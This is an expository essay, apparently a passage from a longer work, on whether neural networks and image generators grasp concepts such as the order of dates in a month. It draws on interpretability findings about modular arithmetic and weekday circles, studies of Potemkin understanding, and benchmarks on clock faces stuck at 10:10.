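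Small networks can discover the rotation method for themselves. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on addition with a modulus and worked out how they did it. The modulus was 113, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the network treats each number as a rotation and combines the two rotations. It represents the numbers *a* and *b* by the cosines and sines of the angles *wa* and *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. It can then get the angle of the sum from identities taught at school, such as

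cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The network gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest, at 1, when *c* is the correct remainder. With a single value of *k*, the best wrong answers score nearly as high, at 0.998. Different wrong answers score best for each *k*, so the correct one stands out when the network adds the scores for several values. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight values of *k*.

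The networks don't start with this algorithm. They first memorise the training examples and only much later become able to solve new problems, a delay that researchers call grokking. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, describe a typical case in which a transformer learned division modulo 97. After fewer than 1,000 training steps, it got 99 per cent of the training problems right. It got almost none of the new problems right for tens of thousands more steps, and reached 99 per cent on them at about 79,000 steps.

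Nanda and colleagues found that the change develops gradually, although it looks sudden from outside. After the network had memorised its examples, training slowly built the general algorithm while the network still relied mainly on the memorised answers. The network began to solve new problems only in the last phase, when training removed those answers.

This result refutes the idea that training on examples can only produce a store of examples. Someone who thinks that concepts and patterns differ in degree might also take it as an example of a pattern growing into a concept. It is an imperfect example, because the memorised answers and the algorithm are separate mechanisms whose relative strength changes gradually.

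It is less clear that a network would learn an algorithm for the days of the week. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible sums, while addition modulo 7 has only 49, few enough to memorise easily. Even when networks do learn a general method, the method can vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* notes that changing the training settings can lead to a different circuit for the same task.

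### How one language model adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "two days after Saturday" by adding numbers as it would in an ordinary sum, rather than by rotating around its weekday circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

They found this by copying part of the model's internal activity from one question to another. When they copied the result for "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from month questions into addition problems gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never gave a month. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February.

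Most of the adding takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in one part of one layer. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 per cent. These 28 included nearly all the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours.

The model does use rotation, but around circles that suit decimal numbers. One group of neurons represents whether the sum is odd or even, and others represent its remainder after division by numbers such as five and ten. The weekday circle is present where the model reads the starting day, and a circle for the answer appears only in later layers, after the addition. This is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day but didn't establish how the model added to it. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so others may work differently.

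A mechanism used in four tasks is good evidence for the graded view, which is based on how many uses a piece of knowledge has. The model was weakest at converting its result back to a month or weekday. For intervals of up to one cycle, it answered 82 per cent of month questions and 92 per cent of weekday questions correctly, and most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". For longer intervals, the transfers showed that it had often computed the right sum even when it gave the wrong month, such as 30 for twenty months after October. Drawing a calendar page requires a similar conversion after every Saturday, when the dates continue but the weekdays start again.

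### From the circle to a page of dates

Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early on Monday" shifted the model's point slightly towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously through the week. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, checked this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When Gupta and colleagues pushed the point halfway to the next day, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by about a minute. An equally strong push in another direction changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. These would work as well as a continuous ring for drawing a calendar,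 which has no cells between days.

The weekday circle shows that a language model can learn from text that the days repeat in a fixed order. The experiments show that some models use this order to answer questions about weekdays. However, Gupta and colleagues point to work showing that such circles can arise from correlations in the training data, so the shape alone is weak evidence that a model understands what a week is.

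Knowing the order of the weekdays is also only a small part of drawing a month. The 3rd, 10th, 17th, 24th and 31st of December 2026 are all Thursdays and would share one point on the circle. A system that tracked only that point could write 17 in two rows of the Thursday column, because both entries would match it. The system also needs a count that runs to 31 without restarting every seven days. Llama's addition neurons might supply one, because they distinguish 9 from 21 even though both lead to September.

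These findings also come from language models, so they don't show whether a diffusion model has a weekday circle or would use one while turning noise into the strokes of a 17.

### Eyes in prose, code and text drawings

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), writing in *Circuits Updates*, looked inside a language model for concepts that it uses when it draws pictures by writing text. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Some of the pictures were in SVG, a code that describes a picture as a list of shapes with positions and colours. Others were ASCII art, which is made of letters and punctuation marks. The researchers looked for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that they can match with a meaning.

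Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the main results. The same feature became active at the eyes of a face in ASCII art, at the eyes in SVG code and at mentions of eyes in prose in various languages. Circles in the SVG code activated it only when they were part of something that activated the features for a face, so it did not simply detect round shapes. When the researchers gave the model the code for a smiling face and turned the "smile" feature down, the model drew a frown. Turning up "owl" or "cat" produced faces resembling those animals.

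This is close to what the graded view requires, since one internal state has a similar role in three formats and depends on what surrounds it. It also makes it more plausible that a model uses the same knowledge of dates when it draws a calendar in SVG as when it writes about dates, though the researchers did not test calendars. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like a colleague's thoughts at a lab meeting.

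Finding features for the parts of a picture doesn't show that the model represents how the parts fit together. Willison has long tested models by asking for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle, and Tarng and colleagues found features such as "wheels" and "feet" active over the matching pieces of code. All of these features could be active in the right places even if the drawing put the pelican's feet nowhere near the pedals. A feature for "17" would help a model write the number clearly but wouldn't stop it from writing the number twice.

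### Two networks that draw the same skull

The main objection to the graded view is that a network may be badly organised internally even when its output is perfect. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A network is fractured if it handles one idea with several disconnected mechanisms, as a badly written program might repeat a calculation in several files. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, so that changing a person's hair colour also changes the leaves in the background. They suspect that ordinary training tends to produce networks with both faults. Their ideal, a unified factored representation, has one mechanism for each idea and keeps separate ideas apart.

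Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. Each picture came from its own small network, which took the position of a pixel and returned its colour. The picture therefore shows everything the network can do, and researchers can display the activity of each neuron as a picture too.

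One of the pictures people bred was a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights, and used gradient descent to train it to draw this skull. Gradient descent is the usual method of training a network, which adjusts it in small steps to reduce its errors. The trained network's skull looked identical to the bred one.

The networks were very different inside. In the bred network, the left and right sides matched from an early layer onwards, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network was a patchwork of irregular shapes, with no symmetry until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened the skull's mouth and another made it wink, whereas changing a weight in the trained network only distorted the picture. They also checked whether combinations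 of neurons revealed an order that single neurons did not, but the trained network still looked disorganised.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can be equivalent in everything we observe but differ when we intervene on them. For example, a calendar generator that had learned the order of the dates separately for each row of the page could draw all 28 layouts correctly, yet nothing inside it would correspond to "the next day" in general.

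Kumar and colleagues think that larger models show signs of the same fault. When they gave GPT-3 three pencils, two pens and four erasers to add up, it answered 9 in all three trials. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it wrongly answered 10 every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, OpenAI's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but failed each time it was asked to add one to an ape's hand. These examples suggest that the systems did not apply one general procedure to every subject, but there were only a few trials, and the generator may have been bad at drawing apes' hands.

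A more serious limitation of the skull experiment is that each network learned a single picture. One skull gives a network little basis for learning that skulls are symmetrical, while a commercial image generator learns from an enormous number of faces. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples might unify a network, perhaps through something like grokking, but they doubt that this would help with subjects on which there is little data. The bred network also had a special history, because symmetry appeared in its ancestors long before anything like a skull did, and later generations built on it.

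### Does a tangled network matter?

One reply is that if the picture is right, its origins don't matter. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether they matter when a network has to learn something new. Their simplest example is the function *y* = |*x*|, whose graph is a V. They built one network by hand to compute

|*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

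and trained others on points from the graph. In the hand-built network, a single weight can change the slope of both arms of the V. Lehman and Stanley then retrained the networks to make the V flatter and then steep again, twenty times over, using only positive values of *x*. The hand-built network remained nearly correct for negative values, while the trained ones became much worse.

The advantage depended on small steps and on changes that suited the network, and it disappeared when the new target was a saw-tooth. The results for the skull were similar. After repeated training to open and close its mouth, the bred network kept the rest of the face intact, while the trained network's face deteriorated. Both did badly when trained to paint an X on one side of the face. Most of the suitable changes came from varying the bred network's own weights, which might have favoured it unfairly, but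 it also did better on two changes made with an image editor.

A calendar generator with a single mechanism for ordering the dates might benefit in the same way. If engineers retrained it on the first two rows of a month that begins a day later, it might move the dates in the other rows too.

Another reply is that gradient descent can produce orderly networks under the right conditions. Sheppard and colleagues trained a second network to compress the first network's internal activity, and rewarded the first when its activity was easy to compress. The internal patterns became more regular, and a transformer learned division modulo 97 in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote this paper and also proposed the original hypothesis with others, so independent work is especially useful here. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow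 Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained networks on the skull and other pictures and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns clearer and more symmetrical. The method worked well only at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture, and three standard ways of removing weights failed completely.

All of these networks are tiny compared with a commercial generator, and the evidence from larger models is mixed. Llama's addition neurons are the kind of shared mechanism that Kumar and colleagues hope for. But Kumar and colleagues cite other work in which Claude added 36 and 59 partly by making a rough estimate.

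Supporters of the graded view can accept that many networks are tangled. They would say a tangled network has less of a concept than an orderly one, even if the two draw identical pages, because it can use what it knows in fewer ways. Children's early knowledge is patchy too. The two-year-old who gave each dog a treat but did not give each train a pea may have had a mechanism for dogs and none yet for trains.

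## The view that the systems have the concept but fail to draw it

Alternatively, the boy may have known how to give each train one pea but not done it, perhaps because he was bored or saw no point in feeding peas to trains. People often understand things that they don't show in what they do. Similarly, a system that draws a month with two 17ths might have the concept of a month and go wrong only in drawing it.

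### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a person knows, from performance, which is what the person does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that we need it to interpret machines' failures. Native speakers of English sometimes say "I swimmed" although they know the past tense. They also get lost in sentences like "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit ran away", because they run out of working memory. Neither mistake shows that they don't know English grammar. But if they can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, it's because they don't know the language.

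To find out whether knowledge is missing, psychologists remove other obstacles and test again. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When an experiment requires them only to look, they look longer at an object that floats without support, which shows that they expect it to fall. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tracts. So researchers brought up a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, even though he didn't need to speak.

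Any failure could be blamed on performance rather than a missing concept, so anyone who makes this argument should be able to name an obstacle, and removing that obstacle should reduce the failure.

Firestone applies this reasoning to networks that classify images. Some of them confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. They had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they could not answer "grey and white bars". When people had to choose from such labels, they picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict, so the list explains part of the networks' strange labelling. A fixed list of labels does not explain another failure, in which nine networks were trained to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different and all stayed at or near chance. People master one of these problems after six examples, but the best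 network was still no better than chance on it after a million. Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the ability itself. Noticing a second 17 in a drawn calendar also requires judging that two things are the same, though the networks in that study were far simpler than current image generators.

On this view, a chatbot that fails the calendar-drawing test has the concept of a calendar but has trouble drawing one. It may be able to state the rules, correct someone else's page and write code that prints December 2026, and still draw a faulty page. This is unsurprising if the chatbot passes the request to a separate image generator, as ChatGPT once did. The argument is more interesting when a single network both states the rules and draws the page.

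### How often a whole page comes out right

If a system draws each of the 31 dates correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the probability of a faultless December is

P = *p*³¹

| Dates drawn correctly | Average mistakes per page | Faultless pages |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.55 | 20% |
| 98% | 0.62 | 53% |
| 99% | 0.31 | 73% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% |

A system that draws 98 per cent of the dates correctly can still get nearly half of its pages wrong, and someone who saw those pages might conclude that it has no idea what a month is. To get 95 per cent of its pages right, it could make only about one mistake in 600 dates.

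By the same calculation, if each date had a 98 per cent chance of being right, nearly three-quarters of the faulty pages would have just one wrong date. Rare slips could explain a page on which a single 18 has turned into a 17, but not one on which every row starts by repeating the last date of the row above.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A generator that starts with a bad grid will probably get many dates wrong on that page and few on others. If it draws three-quarters of its pages perfectly and gets 80 per cent of the dates right on the rest, it gets 95 per cent of all dates right, and 75 per cent of its pages are faultless, rather than the 20 per cent expected if mistakes were independent. Conversely, a generator that made exactly one mistake on every page would get 97 per cent of its dates right but never produce a faultless page. We therefore can't infer how well a system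 draws a date from its proportion of faulty pages unless we also know how the mistakes are distributed.

It also doesn't show what kind of mistakes they are. A smudged 18 is badly drawn, but a clear 17 in the cell for the 18th is a well-drawn wrong number, so the error happened before the system drew it. That error could be a slip, as when people write 17 but mean 18, or the system may not know what comes after 17.

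### From the right answer to the wrong picture

*GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models to find where knowledge gets lost. Many were "unified" models, which both interpret and generate images. One part of the benchmark covers 300 animals, plants and places. The unified models with reported recognition scores identified 87 to 97 per cent of these in photographs. Their drawings scored much lower, but on a different scale, which measures how closely an image resembles real photographs, so we can't subtract one score from the other.

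Li and colleagues made a better comparison by requesting the same subject in two ways. They named it in one request, for instance as the *Charging Bull* in New York, and in the other described it as a sculpture that Arturo Di Modica cast in 1989 and that stands beside the city's stock exchange. All the models they compared did worse with the description. The models could draw the subject, but often didn't when they first had to work out what it was. This alone doesn't show that they had worked it out, because recognising a bronze bull in a photograph is easier than identifying it from its history.

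In one case, though, Li and colleagues could see the model's reasoning. They gave BAGEL, an open unified model, a description of a famous phrase to put in a picture. BAGEL wrote that the phrase was "I Have a Dream" and gave itself a more explicit prompt, but the picture didn't contain the words. When the researchers submitted that prompt as a new request, BAGEL drew them. So the first attempt failed in the step from reasoning to drawing. This is very good evidence for the competence view, though it is a single example.

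The scores suggest that this doesn't happen everywhere. On 60 short quotes and slogans, BAGEL's score fell from 0.163 without written reasoning to 0.120 with it, where 1 would mean that every required word appeared. On arithmetic, a typical request was for a photo of ducks and dogs, four animals with ten legs between them, and an image passed only if it showed three ducks and one dog. BAGEL's score on these requests rose from 0.056 to 0.249 with reasoning. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, scored 0.362.

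The benchmark also includes sudoku, which resembles the calendar because it is a grid of numbers with a rule against repeats. The models received a picture of an unfinished puzzle and had to return a picture of the solution. The highest score was 0.249, and the researchers often saw clean grids with wrong digits.

Li and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is the connection between the language model and the part that draws. In many unified models, this connection compresses the result of the reasoning into a limited number of signals, which can lose exact details. A plan for December with 31 dates in the right cells could easily lose details this way. If they are right, engineers could remove this obstacle.

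### Clear lettering, faulty reasoning

If drawing were the only obstacle, a picture with perfectly legible writing should contain reasoning as good as the same system's text. Hong and Zhou (2026) tested something close to this in *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*. They had image models write out solutions to 500 competition-style maths problems as pictures of a printed page. A language model graded the final answers and each step. They also had GPT-5.2 solve the same problems in ordinary text.

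| Model | Answers correct | Steps valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, in text | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 73% | 85% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-Image-1.5, medium quality | 52% | 62% |
| GPT-Image-1.5, low quality | 1% | 13% |

The last two rows favour the competence view. They come from the same image model at two quality settings, and the proportion of correct answers rose from 1 per cent at the lower setting to 52 per cent at the higher one. The model's knowledge of mathematics presumably did not change. But we can't be sure the setting affected only the drawing, because a model that spends more computation on a picture might also reason better.

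Poor legibility doesn't explain the rest of the gap. Hong and Zhou estimated that 99.6 per cent of the characters in Gemini's maths pictures were clear and that 90 per cent of the pictures were clear throughout, yet fewer than half of its steps were valid. GPT-Image-1.5 at medium quality had even clearer lettering, but more than a third of its steps were wrong. The gap was much smaller on easier material. GPT-Image-2 answered 97 per cent of school science questions correctly, compared with 99 per cent for GPT-5.2 in text.

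Gemini got 76 per cent of the answers right although the steps it wrote out were mostly wrong, so it must have reached many of the answers some other way. It may have solved the problems internally and then failed to write out the working. Hong and Zhou say they can't rule this out without examining the models' internal states. Gemini may instead have remembered the answers, since the problems come from a public collection that developers commonly use to train models.

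Judging a system only by its drawings or answers can therefore underestimate or overestimate what it understands. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined this with visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. The researchers judged the rule each solver stated as well as the answer. About 17 per cent of the models' rules were correct but missed the idea behind the puzzle, compared with 5 per cent of people's.

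### Meeting every requirement at once

A calendar page has to meet several kinds of requirement at once. In *InfoSceneBench* (November 2026), Xu, Mao and colleagues tested how well 16 image generators do this, using 281 requests for posters, receipts, diagrams and similar images. They scored each picture from 0 to 100 on four things: whether the text was right, whether colours and other properties belonged to the right elements, whether the layout followed the request, and whether the information fitted together. In one failure of the last kind, a chart's label for the highest temperature pointed to the wrong value.

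With a pass mark of 90, the generators passed a given requirement 33 per cent of the time on average, but passed all four only 11 per cent of the time. GPT Image 2, the best of them, passed all four in 56 per cent of its pictures. Of the 1,057 pictures that passed on text, almost half failed at least one other requirement.

If the four requirements were independent, a 33 per cent pass rate on each would mean that only about 1 per cent of pictures met them all (0.334⁴ ≈ 0.012). The actual figure is nine times higher, so the successes cluster in the same pictures. Some of this clustering is because the average combines strong generators that pass most requirements with weak ones that pass hardly any. The study doesn't show whether the generators had the concepts they failed to draw, because nobody asked them to answer the same requests in text.

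The Language Log blog post *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) collected pictures in which GPT-5 had labelled the parts of an animal or a hand. In one, the possum looked reasonable, but the label "nose" pointed to a leg and "tail" to a foot. The linguist Mark Liberman remarked that a student would instead produce a very bad drawing with correct labels. One commenter pointed out that the language model was probably calling a separate image generator. The pictures don't show which part of the system misplaced the labels.

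### Correct definitions and incorrect examples

The strongest objection to this view is that some systems also fail to apply concepts in plain text, where they have nothing to draw. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, GPT-4o correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

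The argument starts from why exams work for people. No exam can ask about every possible haiku, but a few questions are enough because people misunderstand things in a small number of orderly ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. Similarly, someone who thought a week had six days would draw rows of six and also say "six" when asked, so one question about the week would reveal the mistake.

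Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise. Let an interpretation *f* of a concept assign 1 to every definition or example that it counts as valid and 0 to every other. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F*ₕ the set of all the interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

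A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. The same conclusion follows for a language model only if it misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. A model that misunderstands them differently could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation, so its exam results would be weak evidence of what it understands.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers used definitions as keystones. They had seven language models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

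- They classified examples, for instance by judging whether two words form a slant rhyme.
- They generated an example that met extra conditions, such as a game in which one player has a strategy that is best whatever the other does.
- They edited an example, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

When a model defined the concept correctly, it still failed 40 per cent of the generation tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. For classification, the paper gives a rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing would score 1, which means about 28 per cent of the answers were wrong.

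Individual results differ widely from the averages. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases, whereas Gemini 2.0 failed all of its generation tasks in game theory. Some of those tasks had conditions that have little to do with the concept, such as a ban on using the same number twice in a table of payoffs, so a model could have the concept and still fail by repeating a number.

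### Does the objection succeed?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people, because students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Its author also criticises Mancoridis and colleagues for not giving the tasks to people, but guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. The post wrongly halves all three failure rates to undo the paper's rescaling, although the paper had doubled only the classification rate.

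Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They repeated the analysis with longer keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. They also give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, in response to the worry that the tasks might be too hard for people. They chose these examples themselves, so we still don't know how often people would fail.

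Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner argues that this bias threatens the validity of comparisons between people and machines. People don't always follow their own rules. In *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), participants stated how much of an object had to be recoloured before they would name it by the new colour, and then judged pictures. At worst, only about 30 per cent of their answers followed the limit they had stated. But more than 80 per cent followed the limit that their answers implied, which suggests that they had a consistent rule and had misjudged the percentage. The inconsistencies were concentrated in borderline cases, and a calendar page with two 17ths isn't one of those.

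In the Potemkin paper, Mancoridis and colleagues tested models for consistency by having each one produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it separately whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, less than 2 per cent. The researchers take such contradictions as a sign that a model holds conflicting ideas of the same concept.

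Supporters of the competence view can read at least some of these contradictions differently. If GPT-4o can recognise that its own line doesn't rhyme, they can argue, it has the concept of rhyme but failed to apply it while writing. Human writers also find such mistakes when they revise their drafts. This defence works only where the later judgement is right. It also doesn't cover o3-mini, which rarely contradicted itself in this test but did poorly in another. In that test, models wrote and answered new questions about a concept, altered some of the answers to make them wrong, and then graded them all. About a third of o3-mini's grades were wrong.

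### Whether a concept has to guide action

The dispute depends partly on what concepts are for. On one view, a concept is a kind of knowledge, and someone can have that knowledge without being able to draw what they know. A paralysed person who has never drawn anything can have the concept of a month, and she will object to a calendar page with two 17ths. Applying a concept to new cases, combining it with other knowledge and rejecting impossible cases don't require the ability to draw, so a system could meet all of these conditions and fail the calendar-drawing test every time.

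Others would say that a system doesn't have a concept if the concept never affects what it does. Gilbert Ryle wrote in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that a boy who can recite the rules of chess accurately but can't make the required moves doesn't know how to play. We credit people with concepts partly to explain and predict what they will do. If a system could only recite "no date appears twice", crediting it with the concept of a date would help us predict only more recitation. Mancoridis and colleagues come close to this position, since they count a failure to use a concept as evidence of not understanding it.

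On both answers, the paralysed woman has the concept, because she uses it when she points out the mistake. A chatbot that writes a working program to print December 2026 has it too, at least if it can do the same for months it has not seen printed. It has acted on what it knows by writing code, which suits it better than painting. The two answers differ on a system that can only state the rules.

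Asking a system that has painted two 17ths to find them on its own page is therefore an important test. If it finds them, its difficulty was probably with drawing. If it doesn't, trouble with drawing can't explain that failure, although the system might just be bad at reading small numbers.

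## Whether errors follow what was common in the training data

A system might also miss the second 17 because it reports the 18 that calendars nearly always have in that position instead of what is there. People make a similar mistake in January when they write the previous year in a date.

Suppose two requests are equally difficult, but one is for something common in the training data and the other for something rare. A system that applies a rule should fail about equally often on both, because the rule holds however rare the examples are. At 35 minutes past the hour, for instance, the minute hand points at the 7 even if few photographs show it there. If the system instead reproduces patterns, it should do better on the common request, and its failures on the rare one should tend to resemble the common one.

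Bayes' rule, which Tenenbaum used to model the number game, shows how the drift could arise. Imagine a generator that has learned from captioned photographs, in which most watches show 10:10, and that now receives a request for a watch showing 2:35:

P(10:10 | request) / P(2:35 | request) = [P(10:10) / P(2:35)] × [P(request | 10:10) / P(request | 2:35)]

The first factor on the right is how many times more common 10:10 is than 2:35 in the photographs. The second is how likely a caption like the request is for a watch at 10:10, divided by how likely it is for one at 2:35. If 10:10 is 500 times as common, and the caption is 100 times as likely for a watch at 2:35 as for one at 10:10, the odds are still 5 to 1 in favour of 10:10. For a person who does as asked, the second factor is zero, so it doesn't matter how common 10:10 is.

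Making errors that follow the common case doesn't prove that a system lacks the concept. Someone who writes 2025 in January 2026 knows what year it is, but slips occasionally, and a reminder usually prevents the mistake. If a system kept producing the common case when plainly asked for something else, its errors would be harder to explain as slips.

### Watches at ten past ten

Watch advertisements have shown 10:10 for decades. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, measured how hard it is to make image generators draw any other time. Each image had to contain three identical clocks in a row, and the times requested were 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, all far from 10:10. There were four versions of the request:

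- One gave no time.
- One gave the times in digits.
- One described the hands in words. For 2:35, the hour hand pointed seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3, and the minute hand pointed exactly at the 7.
- One added to this description a plain drawing of three dials with the hands in the right places.

Two AI models read the clocks in 1,799 images without access to the original requests. A third model settled most of their disagreements, and Cazzaniga decided the last 20 dials.

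When the request gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67 per cent of the 276 images from 52 generators. These images aren't mistakes, since any time would have met the request, and a photographer who can tell the time would also choose 10:10. The figure shows how strong the default is, but it isn't evidence for any one of the four views over the others.

Cazzaniga gave the other versions only to the 20 current models, two of which could not accept the drawing:

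| Request | Images | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 | Single clocks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time | 180 | – | 69% | – |
| Digits | 180 | 34% | 21% | 43% |
| Hands described in words | 180 | 30% | 18% | 46% |
| Words and a drawing | 162 | 75% | 2% | 83% |

The errors with digits were often close to 10:10, the common case. A clock counted as 10:10 if its hour hand was between 9.7 and 10.6 on the dial and its minute hand was between 6 and 14 minutes. Hands placed at random would meet both conditions about 1 per cent of the time. Of the 309 incorrect clocks, 136 (44 per cent) met them. If the system had a rule for placing the hands and sometimes made mistakes in applying it, there would be no reason for so many of its errors to fall at 10:10.

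Cazzaniga found no evidence that describing the hands' positions in words helped the generators. The difference from giving the time in digits was −4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −10 to +1. The description should have helped if the generators' only difficulty were working out where the hands go at 2:35. Many generators therefore could not put a hand where the words placed it, which is a more basic failure than not knowing how clocks show the time. This fits the rule view's claim that these systems cannot apply a relation such as "points at" to whatever position they are given.

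The same generators could draw the hands at unusual angles once they had a diagram to follow, so their trouble was not with drawing hands. Supporters of the competence view can cite this 75 per cent result, but having a diagram to copy mostly removes the need for the concept, because a generator can copy it without knowing that the hands show a time. Cazzaniga adds that some generators also copied the diagram's flat look, and that simpler dials may be easier to draw or read.

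In six images from a pilot study, the requested time appeared as text on the dial, for instance in the date window, while the hands pointed to 10:10. The world-model view predicts this kind of mistake. Anyone who thought of a watch as a device for telling time would see that this one showed two different times.

The averages combine generators that behave very differently. If each clock had an independent 43 per cent chance of being right, only 8 per cent of images would have all three right, and the actual figure with digits was 34 per cent. Some generators got nearly everything right and others nearly nothing:

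| Generator | Clocks at 10:10 when no time was requested | Images all right: digits | Words | Words and a drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

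Seedream 5 Pro nearly always drew 10:10 when the request gave no time, but drew other times when the request gave them in digits. A person who had seen a lot of watch advertisements might do the same. MAI Image 2.5 drew 10:10 on every clock, whether the request gave no time, digits or a description, so its error is hard to describe as an occasional slip. Ideogram 4.5 had little bias towards 10:10 but never drew all three requested times correctly from text alone. Its failures must have some other cause, so a strong default and an inability to follow the request are separate problems.

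A repeat on a second platform, with 12 of the same generators, gave similar results: 54 per cent of images were fully right with digits, 50 per cent with words and 81 per cent with the drawing. But the study used only three clock times and never requested 10:10. It shows what the generators draw when they get the time wrong, but it doesn't directly compare a common request with a rare one.

### From numbers to angles

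Older generators did much worse. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) asked four of them, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, for clocks showing every quarter-hour. Fewer than 1 per cent of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position. If the hands were placed at random, about one clock in 900 would. The generators often drew familiar positions such as 10:10 instead. When asked for a certain fraction of a pizza or another round object, they tended to draw the whole thing or an ordinary slice.

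Güzelant and colleagues then gave Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old generator, the angles of the hands as numbers. For a time of *h* hours and *m* minutes, the angles are

θ_hour = 2π((*h* mod 12) + *m*/60)/12, θ_minute = 2π*m*/60

They represented each angle by its sine and cosine, which puts the minutes on a circle, like the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in language models. A small network turned these values into tokens, which replaced words in the request. After further training, 63 to 78 per cent of the clocks were right, depending on who or what read them. For fractions, accuracy rose from roughly 20 per cent to 89.5 per cent, and it was 84.9 per cent for fractions not in the training set.

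An old generator can therefore draw clock hands in most positions if the request gives the angles in a suitable form. This seems to support Cazzaniga's suggestion that the weak point is turning words into geometry. But the new training pictures also covered the whole twelve hours, so 10:10 was no longer common in them. Part of the improvement may come from the balanced pictures rather than the angles.

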